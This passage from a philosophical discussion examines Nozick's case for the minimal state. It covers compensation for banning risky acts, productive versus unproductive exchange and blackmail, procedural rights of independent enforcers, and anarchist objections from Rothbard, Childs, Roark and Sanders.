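On Nozick's principle, the neighbours may have a right to forbid the driver to drive, but only provided they compensate him. Many people will suspect that this is incoherent. If the neighbours have a right to stop him, they owe him nothing for exercising it. If they don't, they should leave him alone, and paying him is no substitute. Nozick raised this dilemma himself and called it "too short", because it leaves out the possibility of a right that depends on paying compensation.

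Anarchists had already used a similar dilemma against defenders of a minimal state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) describes an open letter that Childs wrote to the novelist Ayn Rand in 1969. Rand believed that nobody may initiate force and that there should be a minimal state. Childs asked what her state would do when a citizen set up a rival protection service. It would be initiating force if it shut the service down, but it would lose its monopoly, and so no longer be a state, if it let the service operate. Nozick's conditional right offers another answer, which is that the state may stop the citizen if it compensates him.

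A right can depend on payment without contradiction, as when a government may take land for a road only if it pays the owner. So the neighbours could have a conditional right to stop the driver, but Nozick still needs to show that they do. The driver's case gives him some support. If the neighbours were allowed to stop the driver without paying him, one man who had done nothing wrong would bear the whole burden of everyone else's safety. If they were not allowed to stop him, they would have to share the road with a man who may lose consciousness at the wheel. Forbidding him to drive and paying him avoids both results. Rabinowitz says that Nozick offers no argument for the principle, but this seems to be one, although it concerns who should bear a burden and has little to do with rights.

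The neighbours know who the driver is and could offer him money to stop. If driving is within his rights, it is hard to see why they don't have to make that offer before forbidding him to drive. He may refuse it, but Nozick had not allowed a victim's refusal to excuse a boundary crossing.

Mack explains this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by saying that, for Nozick, only a liability rule protects the rights of people who impose moderate risks. But a liability rule would normally require the neighbours to cover the driver's whole loss of 4,500 dollars and the factory owner's lost profits. Nozick saw this and warned against treating the ban as an ordinary boundary crossing with compensation. One could try to redraw the boundary so that a ban crosses it only when it disadvantages someone, but Nozick thought this would distort the matter.

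On Nozick's view, then, the driver has neither a full right to drive nor an ordinary claim to compensation if others stop him. Warren thinks that Nozick's attempt to justify the state fails, and sees a central problem in his quietly adopting a restricted conception of natural rights instead of an absolute one. This is a fair complaint from an anarchist who thought that he and Nozick had started from the same rights. It is less clear that anyone can avoid restricting rights here. An absolute right not to be endangered would forbid all driving, while an absolute right to do whatever does not actually hurt anyone would protect the man with the revolver whenever the chamber was empty.

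### Paying people not to harm you

Nozick still had to explain why the neighbours need not bargain with the driver. Suppose they would pay up to $10,000 a year to keep him off the road, and he would stop for $4,500. In a bargain like the film company's for the meadow, the driver would get some of the gain. Nozick said the driver may not claim any of it. The money he could have charged for not driving, if others had let him drive, is not part of his loss from the ban.

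His reason was a distinction between productive and unproductive exchanges. If you buy bread from a baker, you are better off than if the baker did not exist. If you pay a gangster not to burn down your shop, you are no better off than if he didn't exist or had left you alone. Nozick thought people should bargain over the gains only when both sides benefit in the way you and the baker do.

He then had to refine this, because sometimes you would be better off without someone who is entitled to charge you. Suppose your neighbour plans to build something hideous on his own land, as he has a right to do, and you pay him not to. Nozick counted the exchange as productive if your neighbour really wanted to build it, but unproductive if he invented the plan just to sell you his promise to drop it. Nozick's test for such cases is whether one side would be no worse off if everybody knew that such deals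 were impossible. In the second case, your neighbour would never have thought of the building if he could not sell his promise, so you would lose nothing.

Blackmail fails the test in the same way. The victim values the silence he pays for, but he would be just as well off if the blackmailer did not exist, and no worse off if no one could sell silence. Nozick concluded that a blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, so one who gives up nothing may charge nothing. A writer who discovers a man's secret while researching a book may ask him to make up the royalties she would lose by leaving it out. If the book would earn her 50,000 dollars with the secret and 40,000 without it, she may charge him 10,000, even if he would pay 100,000.

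Handfield uses this distinction to work out what people owe for different bans. If a man threatens to play Russian roulette on you merely so that you will pay him to stop, you may forbid it and owe him nothing. If he sincerely wants to play, he loses something by the ban, but Nozick does not count the loss as a disadvantage, so you still owe him nothing. The man with epilepsy is sincere and does suffer a disadvantage, so his neighbours must compensate him for it. If the exchange had been productive, they would have owed him at least what he could have got by bargaining.

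But the driver does not fit Nozick's account of blackmail very well. If his neighbours could not pay him to stop, he would go on driving and endangering them. So they lose something if the exchange is impossible, as you would if your neighbour sincerely wanted to put up a hideous building and could not sell you a promise not to. Yet the driver, unlike your neighbour, is not allowed to bargain.

Nozick answered that the ban gives the neighbours only a smaller chance that the driver will cross their boundaries, which it would be wrong for him to do deliberately. The hideous building crosses nobody's boundary. This difference explains why we don't think the driver should profit from his neighbours' fear of him. But this explanation assumes that the neighbours are already entitled to some protection against the risk, and Nozick had found no way to say how much risk violates a person's rights.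 So we have to decide on other grounds whether the driving is risky enough to forbid before we can use productive exchange to show that the driver gets no share of the gain.

The rule is also incomplete when the people who impose a ban gain something besides safety. Rabinowitz asks two questions that Nozick did not answer: whether they must then share the extra benefit with the person they stopped, and whether it matters which benefit they were mainly after.

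### Harm and the violation of rights

Nozick's principle covers acts that "might harm" others. In his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Mack calls it astonishing that almost nobody has noticed that Nozick did not write "might violate rights". An act can harm someone without violating anyone's rights, as when a new bakery ruins the old one across the street. If the principle covered all harm, the old baker could forbid the new one to open, as long as he compensated the new baker for any disadvantage.

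Nozick clearly did not want this. When he set out what the driver may claim, he spoke of a smaller chance of a boundary crossing, so a defender can read the principle as limited to risks of boundary crossing, which would not allow the new bakery to be forbidden. This reading suits the cases Nozick needed for his argument about the state, because an independent who punishes an innocent client violates the client's rights.

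The limit is harder to apply to blackmail. A blackmailer who came by true information honestly may harm his victim by publishing it, but it isn't obvious that he would violate any right. Mack thinks Nozick was able to say that people may suppress blackmail if they duly compensate the blackmailer because he used the word "harm". He adds that his 2026 paper identifies implications of this view that should have made Nozick uncomfortable. Nozick quoted and disagreed with Rothbard, who held that blackmail would be legal in a free society because the blackmailer sells a service and neither uses nor threatens violence.

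If the principle of compensation does not cover blackmail, Nozick has to justify prohibiting it on the ground that the exchange is unproductive. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, reads him as thinking this ground sufficient, and agrees that it gives at least some reason for prohibition, since an unproductive payment seems only to move money from one person to another. Wysocki also argues that Nozick's ban on such exchanges need not conflict with his ban on fraud. Even if Nozick is consistent, an anarchist can accept that a payment merely moves money and still deny that anyone may use force to prevent it. A defender of the minimal state does not need to win this argument, because he can stop people from endangering others' rights without forbidding anyone to sell silence.

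### Rich and poor

The principle seems at first unfair to poor people, who may be unable to compensate those whose dangerous acts they want to stop. Nozick dealt with this later in the book, where he said that a community of subsistence farmers could restrain a dangerous person if they gave up enough to make their position about equal to his.

Rabinowitz argues that the principle is unfair to the rich because it requires compensation only for people whom a prohibition disadvantages. Suppose some very poor people settle beside a dangerous factory, and the owner cannot afford to make it safe. They may order him to close it and owe him nothing, because he is a skilled businessman who can find other work and so isn't disadvantaged. Now suppose a different group of poor people uses charitable donations to open a factory, which will lift them out of poverty only if they use the same dangerous process.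 The neighbours may not stop them without compensating them for this disadvantage, which would be extremely expensive, so the neighbours will probably have to live with the danger until the owners are no longer poor. Most of us don't think that the amount of danger someone may impose on others depends on how much money he has.

A defender could say that the rich man's factory was there first, and that the settlers knew what they were moving next to. Rabinowitz doubts that Nozick can say this, because Rabinowitz thinks any reason for favouring whoever came first would have to appeal to the good results of doing so. That seems hasty, because Nozick held that people can come to own unowned things by getting to them first, and perhaps someone who runs a dangerous factory beside empty land can acquire a right to keep running it in a similar way.

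This doesn't help with the poor owners' factory. Nozick probably has to accept the result there, since he already said that perhaps we should compensate someone if a ban takes away his only way to earn a living. It is reasonable to ask people to pay when protecting them takes away someone else's livelihood, but the neighbours may not have the money, and the factory is as dangerous to them as it would be if a rich man owned it.

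### Dangers that nobody in particular creates

Nozick's principle does not solve the problem of the thousand lorries, but he did suggest a remedy for small harms that are certain to happen. If someone's pollution costs each person in the United States twenty cents, no individual gains by suing, although the total runs to tens of millions of dollars. Nozick proposed that lawyers could sue on everyone's behalf and share out the money. He also admired J. H. Dales's scheme to sell transferable rights to pollute, but noted that a central body would have to decide how much pollution to allow.

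Nobody in a state of nature is entitled to make that decision. Rabinowitz imagines two protective agencies on opposite sides of a lake. The wind carries smoke from many factories on one side to the people on the other, who fear for their health. No single factory gives off enough smoke to justify closing it. The agency protecting those people can make the factory owners pay for any damage they do, but it cannot make the owners reduce the danger without their consent.

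Suppose instead that one man owns all the factories. Rabinowitz thinks Nozick would treat them as a single activity, so the people nearby could order the owner to reduce the danger or close down. He could avoid this by selling each factory to a different person. The smoke would be the same, but nobody could stop any of the new owners. Nozick might reply that someone who sells his factories just to escape the order is still responsible for the danger, or that the buyers are acting together with him. But neither reply would apply to factories that had always had different owners.

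According to Rabinowitz, Nozick regarded such problems as an inconvenience of the state of nature, which gives people a reason to agree on a common authority. But the agreement would bind only those who joined it, and the factory owners across the lake have little reason to join. Rabinowitz proposes public rules that set how much risk each person in an area may impose, and a special procedure, perhaps a democratic one, for choosing who makes and enforces them. He concedes that this would not by itself show that a state may do more than protect people's rights.

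This would still be a serious problem for Nozick. No individual in a state of nature has the right to make such rules for his neighbours, and Nozick held that a protective agency has only the rights that its clients had as individuals and passed on to it. Without such rules, an agency cannot stop an independent on the ground that there are too many people like him. It must show that his own way of enforcing his rights is dangerous enough to forbid.

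## Why may an independent be stopped from enforcing his own rights?

After discussing risk in the chapter *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk*, Nozick returned in the next chapter to the independent who wants to punish a neighbour for robbing him. The independent has a right to punish robbers, but the agency worries that his way of judging guilt may lead him to punish an innocent person, or punish a guilty one too harshly.

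If an independent uses a very unreliable method to decide who is guilty, such as reading tea leaves, Nozick thought that anyone may stop him in self-defence. This does not depend on the general fear that Nozick used to explain why we forbid assault. An independent who reads tea leaves only once every ten years will not alarm the public, but he is just as dangerous to the person he is about to punish. A method that lets too many guilty people go is also unreliable, but Nozick did not think this was a reason to forbid it.

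### Does he owe it to his neighbours to stop?

The agency could try a quicker argument that would apply however careful the independent was. Its clients have given up private punishment and he enjoys the resulting peace, so perhaps he should give up private punishment too. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart had suggested a similar principle, which Rawls called the principle of fairness. It holds that when people restrain themselves under the rules of a just scheme that benefits everyone, those who have benefited owe them the same restraint.

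Nozick imagined that your neighbours find a public address system and assign everyone, including you, one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick held that you don't owe them the day, because you may have known that a year of this entertainment isn't worth a day of your time. He also argued that nobody may throw a book into your house and then seize money to pay for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on.

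Without such a principle, independents can't easily limit the danger they create together. They could draw lots for a fixed number of permits to punish, but each would do better to stay out of the lottery and keep punishing while the others held back.

Nozick also denied that you may always force people to do what they owe you. He said an argument for an enforceable obligation has to show that the obligation exists and, separately, that others may enforce it. This distinction causes a problem later in his argument.

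### How reliable must his method be?

According to Nozick, the natural-rights tradition gives little guidance about procedural rights, which protect people from punishment by unreliable or unfair methods. A right to the safest known method would soon put an end to punishment, because any method can be made safer by punishing fewer people. Suppose a court convicts 1 in 100 of the innocent people it tries. If it drew lots and punished only one in ten of those it convicted, an innocent defendant's chance of punishment would fall to 1 in 1,000, and a second lottery would lower it to 1 in 10,000.

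Stricter safeguards make it less likely that someone will punish you wrongly, but they also let more criminals go, so you are more likely to become the victim of a crime. Nozick supposed that each person would want to tighten the safeguards until tightening them further would increase the harm he could expect from crime by more than it reduced the harm he could expect from wrongful punishment. People would stop at different points, because some dread wrongful conviction more than robbery and some think it important in itself that the guilty suffer.

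Nozick concluded that you may not forbid someone's method of enforcing his rights just because it is slightly riskier than yours, since yours will be slightly riskier than somebody else's. This holds even if many people share your preference. In a state of nature, people have to tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of their own, but they may forbid much riskier ones.

Suppose an independent condemns 1 in 10 of the innocent people he investigates, and the agency condemns 1 in 100. His method is ten times as dangerous to an innocent person, which seems to count as "far more risky". If another independent condemns 1 in 80, the agency should probably leave him alone.

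Nozick gave no figure of his own, and his wording makes the limit relative because he compares other people's methods with one's own. If the agency condemned 1 in 8 innocent people, it could hardly object to an independent who condemned 1 in 10. If it improved until it condemned only 1 in 1,000, it might be able to forbid an independent to use the 1-in-100 method that it had used the year before. Mack reads Nozick the same way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that the agency cannot honestly claim that its clients have rights against methods hardly riskier than its own.

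A relative limit seems unfair to the independent, who may lose his right to act because the agency has bought better equipment. But if a much safer method is available, it is hard to justify exposing an innocent person to the old one. This is a good reason to stop the independent if he could use the safer method himself or have the agency use it for him. If he can do neither, the agency's improvement gives him nothing, and it is less clear why it should count against him. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but Nozick had already failed to find a fixed amount of risk that violates people's rights.

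Judging methods by how many innocent people they condemn also raises a difficulty. The 1-in-10 independent could match the agency's rate by rolling a ten-sided die whenever he condemns someone, and punishing the person only if he rolls a one. He would let nearly all the robbers go, but Nozick does not count that against a method.

Suppose he investigates 100 people, half of them guilty, and always recognises the guilty ones. He condemns 50 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so 1 in 11 of those he condemns is innocent. He spares nine in ten of each group because of the die, so 1 in 11 of the people he punishes is still innocent, compared with about 1 in 100 for the agency. The die makes him less dangerous, but it doesn't help him tell whether a particular person is guilty.

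### What must he know before he punishes?

Nozick proposed that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, a person who does not know that the condition holds may not do the act. Punishing someone violates his rights unless he is guilty, so an independent who does not know that someone is guilty may not punish him.

Nozick weakened the principle twice. He first limited it to people who know that the act would violate someone's rights unless the condition holds, which he thought acceptable because everyone knows this about punishment. He then required them only to have ascertained that the condition holds "through being in the best feasible position for ascertaining this", rather than to know it. He made the second change partly to avoid arguments with sceptics, since the original principle would forbid all punishment if nobody can really know anything.

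The principle applies even if the person punished is guilty. Suppose the independent reads his tea leaves, concludes that his neighbour robbed him, and beats the neighbour, who did in fact rob him. The independent was right only by luck, so he should not have beaten him.

Nozick compares the independent with someone who steals an object from a thief without knowing that it was already stolen. If anyone may take stolen goods from a thief, the second thief had a right to take it. But he did not know that he had this right, so he acted wrongly. In the same way, Nozick says, the independent violated no right of his guilty neighbour but still acted impermissibly. This lets Nozick argue for a ban without first proving that guilty people have procedural rights, though he does not deny that they have them.

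Nozick also claimed that anyone may punish a person who breaks the principle, provided the punisher is in the best position to find out whether the person broke it and has found that he did. The agency may therefore punish an independent who uses an unreliable method to punish a client against the client's will, even if the client turns out to be guilty. A client who prefers an unreliable method may permit its use on him.

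This does not cover everything an independent might do. If he uses his tea leaves only to decide whose house contains his stolen bicycle, and takes it back without frightening anyone, Nozick would not punish him. If he took it from the thief, he owes nothing, but if he took it from an innocent person, he may have to compensate that person fully.

Nozick's phrase "best feasible position" is unclear. If it means the best position anyone could be in, the independent will fall short whenever the agency has better methods, even if he saw the robbery himself. The agency could then forbid him to use a method that condemned 1 in 80 innocent people, although Nozick said that people must tolerate methods close to their own. It makes more sense to read the phrase as the best position that the person acting could reasonably get into. An independent might then have to let the agency check the fingerprints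 before he punished anyone, if the agency was willing.

### Three kinds of outsider

Mack explains Nozick's view by sorting the people and firms outside the agency by the danger they pose to its clients. Outlaws set out to violate people's rights, or are so reckless that the effect is much the same. The agency may suppress them without compensating them. Reliable enforcers use methods about as safe as the agency's own, and the agency must let them act. Between these are people who mean to respect rights but use methods too risky for the clients to have to tolerate. The agency may stop them only if it compensates them for the disadvantage this causes them.

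In the invented example, the independent who condemns 1 in 80 innocent people is a reliable enforcer, and the one who condemns 1 in 10 probably belongs in the middle group. Someone who condemned 9 in 10 would hardly be better than an outlaw. Mack compares the middle group to a neighbour with a large dead tree that has a 10 per cent chance of falling on your house if a storm comes. You could reasonably require him to have it taken down if you paid some or all of the bill.

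In *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, Roark (2007) raises the related worry that the agency may know only that independents in general make many mistakes. He imagines a society in which people with one skin colour enforce their rights wrongly 70 per cent of the time, and people with another do so 2 per cent of the time. He thinks it would be wrong to forbid someone to enforce his rights just because he belongs to the first group, and that the agency has to know something relevant about that person in particular. This seems right, and Nozick's argument can allow for it, because the independent's method is what matters, and the agency can ask him about that.

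### What if he will not explain his method?

Nozick denied that the agency may punish everyone whose method it has not approved in advance. No individual has this right, because a criminal could then refuse to approve any method and punish whoever tried to punish him. The agency gets its rights from its clients, so it lacks this right too.

But Nozick thought everyone has a right to be shown that the method others are about to use on him is reliable and fair, or "no less so than other procedures in use". The information must be public or available to him. If nobody provides it, he may resist, and his agency may do so for him.

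If he receives the information, he must consider it conscientiously. If he finds the method unreliable or unfair, he may still resist. If he finds it reliable and fair, he must accept its use, which Nozick took to mean not punishing others for using it on him. But he need not take part in the trial, and he may resist the verdict on the ground that he is innocent.

Nozick saw that this leaves open who has to be convinced that a procedure is reliable. A person might trust only tea leaves, or be unable to concentrate while someone explains a trial to him. It would be odd if that made him immune from punishment. Requiring that information be available partly solves this problem, because others must then explain their method to him but need not persuade him.

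So the agency may stop an independent who keeps his method secret, even if the method is excellent. Mack notes that he fits none of the three groups. He is as safe as a reliable enforcer, but the agency has no way to tell. Mack thinks Nozick hid this problem by using "unreliable" both for dangerous enforcers and for safe ones who won't let the agency check their methods.

If the agency investigates and finds its client guilty, it must let the independent punish him and compensate the independent for the delay. Nozick thought the agency owes compensation only for any disadvantage the delay caused if the independent's method is unreliable, but full compensation if nobody knew how reliable the method was and it proves to be reliable. The agency can recover the money from the client who falsely claimed to be innocent, which should discourage other clients from lying.

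The agency would publish a list of the methods it accepts. In principle an independent could use a reliable, publicly known method that was not yet on the list, though Nozick thought this would take bravery. An independent has the same right to resist the agency's methods, but he is not strong enough to exercise it.

Rothbard, who expected rival firms to agree on arbitrators in advance, asked why the agency and the independents cannot do the same. Often they could, but Nozick pointed out that two groups may each sincerely think the other's method very dangerous, and may then also disagree about which arbitrator or procedure is reliable enough to settle the matter. Each may even think fighting better than losing. He did not claim that a government solves this problem, since people can find its courts unfair too.

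### Can others forbid whatever is wrong?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack objects that even if the independent may not punish someone, it doesn't follow that others may punish the independent for doing so. An act can be wrong without anyone being entitled to use force against it, as when you abandon an old friend who falls ill. Mack thinks that others may forbid an act only if it violates someone's rights or does something equivalent, and Nozick had just said that an unreliable punisher violates no right of the guilty man. Nozick himself had drawn a similar distinction between having an obligation and other people being allowed to enforce it.

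Nozick's best reply is that the independent endangers people. He compared the independent to a man who plays Russian roulette on someone, which imposes a risk even if the gun does not fire. This is a good reason to stop the independent before he acts, because at that point the protector's client may well be innocent.

The risk the independent imposed is a weaker reason to punish him after everyone has learned that the client was guilty. The man with the revolver risked killing an innocent person, while the independent may have risked only giving the client the punishment he deserved, or perhaps too much. Punishing the independent would help to deter people from using bad methods on the innocent, but Nozick conceded that this does not justify every penalty. If Mack is right, the agency may often stop independents but cannot always punish them. This is a loss for Nozick, because a state claims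 the right to punish people who use force without its permission.

### Does it matter what anyone knows?

Some anarchists think that Nozick's principle confuses what someone knows with what he has a right to do. Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, argued that a victim's right to restitution depends on the facts and not on who knows them. Roark argues for the same conclusion in detail. Suppose Jim breaks Joe's arm, and when Joe comes to collect what he is owed, Jim demands to know how Joe can be sure who did it. Roark thinks that Joe doesn't have to answer and may use force if Jim won't pay. According to Roark, innocent people don't need procedural rights, because anyone who uses force against them already violates their rights over their own bodies. Procedural rights would therefore protect only the guilty, and Roark sees no reason to protect them from discovery.

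If a guilty client has no right to resist, he can't pass one on to his agency. Nozick would answer that the agency does not know its client is guilty. Roark replies that the agency is then claiming a new right, to hold back everyone in a dispute until it has reached a decision. No individual has this right. A stranger who comes across two people fighting may not hold them both down while he works out whom to help. Roark concedes that an agency that does its best to find out the truth might be blameless when it stops an independent whose claim is just, but he thinks it still violates the independent's rights.

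Roark admits that his view of the stranger is controversial, and many people will think the stranger may pull the fighters apart. The facts also settle less than Roark suggests. They give an innocent client a right to resist, but the agency has to decide whether to help him before it knows whether he is innocent. If it does nothing, some innocent clients will suffer injuries that nobody can undo, whereas stepping in will make some robbery victims wait longer for their money, a delay for which the agency can compensate them.

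With the invented figures, the agency would delay 50 just claims to protect 5 innocent people. Most of us would accept this, but Nozick cannot defend it by weighing the harms alone, because he held that nobody may violate one person's rights to protect other people's. He has to say that the right to collect never included a right to collect before anyone could check the claim. His own rule about delay makes this harder to say, because he thought the agency owes full compensation to an independent whose method proves reliable, and people owe full compensation for crossing a boundary.

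Roark and Nozick disagree less than they first appear to. Roark doubts that anyone has a right to punish, and is mainly concerned with restitution. Nozick would not punish an independent who took the right amount from the right person without frightening that person, however bad the independent's method was. They still disagree about whether the agency may make the independent wait.

### Where would the bans stop?

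Rothbard objects that a ban on risky acts has no natural limit. If the agency may use force against people who might violate rights, he argues, it may also lock up all the young men in the social group that commits the most crime, as long as it compensates them with good food and playgrounds. It may also ban alcohol, since drunk people commit more crimes, and compensate everyone with free grape juice. Rothbard thinks we can rule this out only by holding that nobody may use force against a person who is not himself committing an overt act of aggression.

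An independent on his way to beat a client has already chosen his victim and intends to use force, unlike a young man who might commit a crime some day. But it is uncertain whether the client deserves the beating. The principle on knowledge forbids people to do particular things without finding out the facts first, so it does not justify locking anyone up for what he might do later.

Rothbard's objection is stronger against the principle of compensation. Roark imagines Luke, a 21-year-old who, according to reliable tests, is over 90 per cent likely to seriously violate someone's rights. Roark thinks detaining Luke would be unjust even with compensation, and he does not see how Nozick's principle rules it out, although Nozick was sceptical about detaining people for what they might do. Rothbard's own rule avoids this result, but it is less clear than it looks. Roark accepts that you may defend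 yourself before an attacker's knife pierces your skin, so anarchists also have to decide how close a danger must be before they may use force.

Rothbard also denies that anyone can measure these risks, because he thinks we can measure risk only when the same random event happens many times, as with lotteries and roulette wheels. Nozick himself called it "greatly implausible" that we could know exactly how often each method condemns innocent people, so nobody will have figures like 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. We don't need figures to see that reading tea leaves is worse than questioning witnesses. But when two careful methods differ, the agency will have to rely on its own judgement, and Rothbard feared an agency with this power more than he feared one or two unreliable competitors.

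## By what right does one agency forbid, and not its rivals?

Nozick insisted that the dominant agency claims no special right to judge other people's methods. The agency and an independent have an equal right to resist each other's methods. Rothbard's fear would be easy to share if the agency did claim a special right.

If an independent thinks the agency's courts are unreliable and fights off the officers who come for him, the agency will punish him, because it regards its courts as reliable and believes that everyone knows this. If the agency thinks his method of judging guilt by tea leaves is unreliable and stops him from using it, he can't punish anybody. Nozick called this a de facto monopoly. The right to resist bad methods includes a right to stop others from resisting good ones, and only the strongest party can enforce this right against everyone else. So only the agency can guarantee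 its customers that nobody will use a method on them without its approval.

Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, describes the same situation from the independent's point of view. His independent, Joe, reads tea leaves and thinks his neighbours' court hearings are a superstition. He has checked some of their verdicts against the leaves, and most were wrong. Joe concludes that it is dangerous to live near people who decide guilt this way. He is as sure of this as the agency is that he is dangerous, but he is too weak to do anything about it.

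### Does might make right?

Nozick denied that his argument assumes "that might makes right", though it can look as if the strong are imposing their opinion on the weak. He granted that might "does make enforced prohibitions", but held that people have a right to stop methods that really are defective, not ones they merely think defective. Joe has no right to stop the courts, because they are reliable. If the agency misjudges a careful independent and stops him, it violates his rights, however strong it is. Nozick added that people who act for the state have no special immunity from punishment when they violate someone's rights.

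But nobody is in a position to punish the agency for wronging an independent, since the independent would have to defeat it or persuade it to rule against itself. Nozick also expected the agency to favour itself, with a strong tendency to find everyone else's methods unreliable or unfair, even when they were the same as its own. If 5 out of 20 independents use good methods and the agency approves only 2 of those 5, it wrongs the other 3, who have no remedy.

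An anarchist can therefore accept everything Nozick says about rights and still object that some of the agency's bans would be wrongful. Nozick can answer the stronger claim that a monopoly on force must wrong people, because an agency that judged every method correctly would wrong nobody by its bans. He has less to say to someone who expects a powerful agency to make mistakes and sees no way to correct them.

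The agency's strength matters even more when people disagree about right and wrong. Nozick's argument for the ban depends on uncertainty about facts, such as who stole the horse. He asked whether anyone could claim a right to stop another person from punishing a guilty man if everyone knew all the facts. Even then, people might disagree about which acts deserve punishment, and how much. Nozick mostly set such disagreement aside, because he did not want his case for the state to fail if moral philosophers ever agreed.

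His own example of such a disagreement is copyright. Some libertarians think an author owns the right to print his book, and others think anyone who finds a copy may reprint it. Two libertarian agencies could go to war over this. Suppose an independent reprints a book by an agency's client. He and the agency agree about what he did, so the reliability of its courts doesn't matter. If the agency punishes him, it needs to be right about copyright, and he can't test its view any more than he could test its courts.

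### Is the agency a state?

Sanders grants the agency every right Nozick claims for it but still denies that it is a state. By Nozick's own definition, a state announces that it will punish all unauthorised force, and the agency may not rightly announce this because it would be threatening to violate people's rights. If one independent punishes another by a method that satisfies them both, the agency has no business interfering. It must also leave alone an independent whose method it knows to be as good as its own, even when he uses that method against a client.

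Sanders thinks the dominant agency doesn't even have a de facto monopoly, because independents will judge each other's methods in their own quarrels. He also doubts that there must be a strongest agency. One firm might always beat a second, which always beat a third, which always beat the first, as seemed to be happening at the time with the boxers Muhammad Ali, George Foreman and Joe Frazier. None of them could then act on its own judgement without fear of the others. Sanders admits that this does little damage to Nozick, who needs to show only that a state could arise without violating rights.

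Nozick saw that the agency did not fit his definition of a state, so he weakened the definition. He quoted an anthropologist's account of ancient Russia, where the ruling prince kept for himself the power to fine, injure and kill, and punished anyone who harmed another without his permission. Nozick concluded that the dominant agency has almost all the features that anthropologists look for in a state, though he sometimes called it "a statelike entity" as a reminder of the change. Sanders regards this as a tacit admission of failure.

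Nozick's other condition for being a state was that it protects everyone in its territory. Sanders points out that the agency protects only its clients and the independents it forbids to act, and it protects those independents only against its clients. But he thinks universal protection could at most be a condition for a just state. Roark agrees that it isn't part of what makes something a state. If the United States stopped protecting one man at 412 Elm Street, he writes, it would still be a state.

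Much of this dispute is about the word "state". An independent whom the agency forbids to punish its clients faces the same ban whether or not we call the agency a state. But the definition matters to the anarchist, because Nozick promised to show that a state need not violate rights. Actual governments claim to decide who may use force even in quarrels between people who want nothing to do with them. Nozick did not justify this claim, and thought that a state should let its citizens opt out when everyone concerned agrees.

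### May the agency stop its rivals?

Nozick saw that even if an agency may in self-defence forbid risky methods, the same reasoning cannot also justify forbidding people to join a rival that could grow stronger and attack its clients. Otherwise a lone anarchist could forbid his neighbours to hire the first agency, because that would put him at their mercy, and this would undermine Nozick's own argument.

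Nozick showed with a small game that self-interest would push people toward such bans. Ann and Ben each decide whether to join an agency and whether to try to stop the other from joining one. Nozick assigned payoffs to the outcomes but warned that the exact numbers don't matter much. If Ann joins and Ben stays out, she gets 10 and he gets 0. If both join, each gets 5 whether neither interferes or both do, but if only Ann tries to stop Ben, she gets 6 and he gets 4. If neither joins, each gets some amount x.

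Whatever Ben does, joining and trying to stop him is never worse for Ann than her other options, and it is better than staying out as long as x is less than 10. The same is true for Ben. If x is 7, both would be better off with no agency, but each joins and ends up with 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Some writers defend government as the solution to such dilemmas, but Nozick remarked that here it would be the unfortunate outcome of one.

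He therefore needed a moral reason why the agency may not suppress its rivals, and he looked for it in common opinion about war. A country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because its neighbour is growing stronger and might attack some day. Nozick argued that the likelihood of attack does not explain this difference. Suppose that neutral experts put the chance that the growing neighbour will attack within ten years at one in twenty. Suppose instead that the neighbour has begun the countdown on a weapon that has a one-in-twenty chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. The country may defend itself against the weapon, although the danger is no more probable.

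The neighbour with the weapon has already decided to attack, while the neighbour that is arming would still have to decide to. Nozick concluded that people may forbid wrong decisions and the acts that carry them out, as well as dangerous acts that could cause harm without a further wrong decision. They may not forbid an act that is harmless in itself just because it makes the person more likely to choose wrongly later. An independent about to punish someone based on tea leaves has nothing more to decide, so the agency may stop him. Someone joining a rival agency may only want protection, so the agency must allow it.

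Nozick considered the objection that by the time the rival decides to attack, the agency may be too weak to resist. He answered that it is not absurd to make people wait, even at this cost, if the other side has good reasons for what it is doing and has not committed itself to any wrong. He gave no theory of why a future decision should matter so much. Perhaps a person who could still choose well has done nothing to lose his freedom. This seems right about someone who wants to change agencies. It is harder to accept when waiting means almost certain destruction, and many people who would tolerate a strong neighbour would not wait in that case.

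The same distinction helps with Roark's example of Luke, the young man whom tests show to be dangerous. Nozick would say that nobody may lock Luke up while the harm still depends on decisions he has not made. He left a possible exception for people who cannot make such decisions, whom others regard as mechanisms already set going. If detention were ever permissible, the public would have to compensate the people it detained. Nozick imagined a guarded area with resort hotels, so pleasant that some people would try to get in. He wanted to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, and was not recommending the scheme.

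### The cheaper rival

An agency that may not suppress its rivals can stay dominant only as long as it keeps its customers. Childs argued that they would leave, and that the same invisible-hand process that had produced Nozick's state would undo it. Sanders summarises the argument from a paper that Childs read at a conference in New York in 1975.

On Nozick's view, the dominant agency has to bear the cost of protecting the independents it forbids to protect themselves. Childs imagines a new firm that copies the agency's methods. The agency cannot call these methods unreliable, so it must let the firm use them. The new firm doesn't have to pay for the independents, so it can charge less. If the agency charges 100 dollars a year and spends 8 of them on independents, the firm can offer the same service for 92. As clients leave, the cost of the independents falls on fewer people, and those who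 remain have more reason to go. Sanders says that the agency would lose business simply because it is dominant.

Nozick gives part of a reply. He imagined agencies selling two policies, one that protects clients against risky private punishment as well as ordinary crimes, and one that protects them only against ordinary crimes. Only people who buy the fuller policy benefit from the ban on independents, so only they must help pay for it. He expected almost everyone to want the fuller policy. If the new firm leaves its clients exposed to people like Joe, it is selling the lesser policy, which explains its lower price. If it stops Joe, it must compensate him just as the agency does, so it can no longer charge 92 dollars.

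The reply is weaker if the agency has already led the independents to give up their methods. Joe may stop using tea leaves altogether once he has protection against most of his neighbours. The new firm's clients would then be safe from him without paying for it, and Childs's process could begin. Even if every firm paid its share, several firms could forbid the same methods without any of them being dominant. The agency would then have no monopoly, although little would change for Joe.

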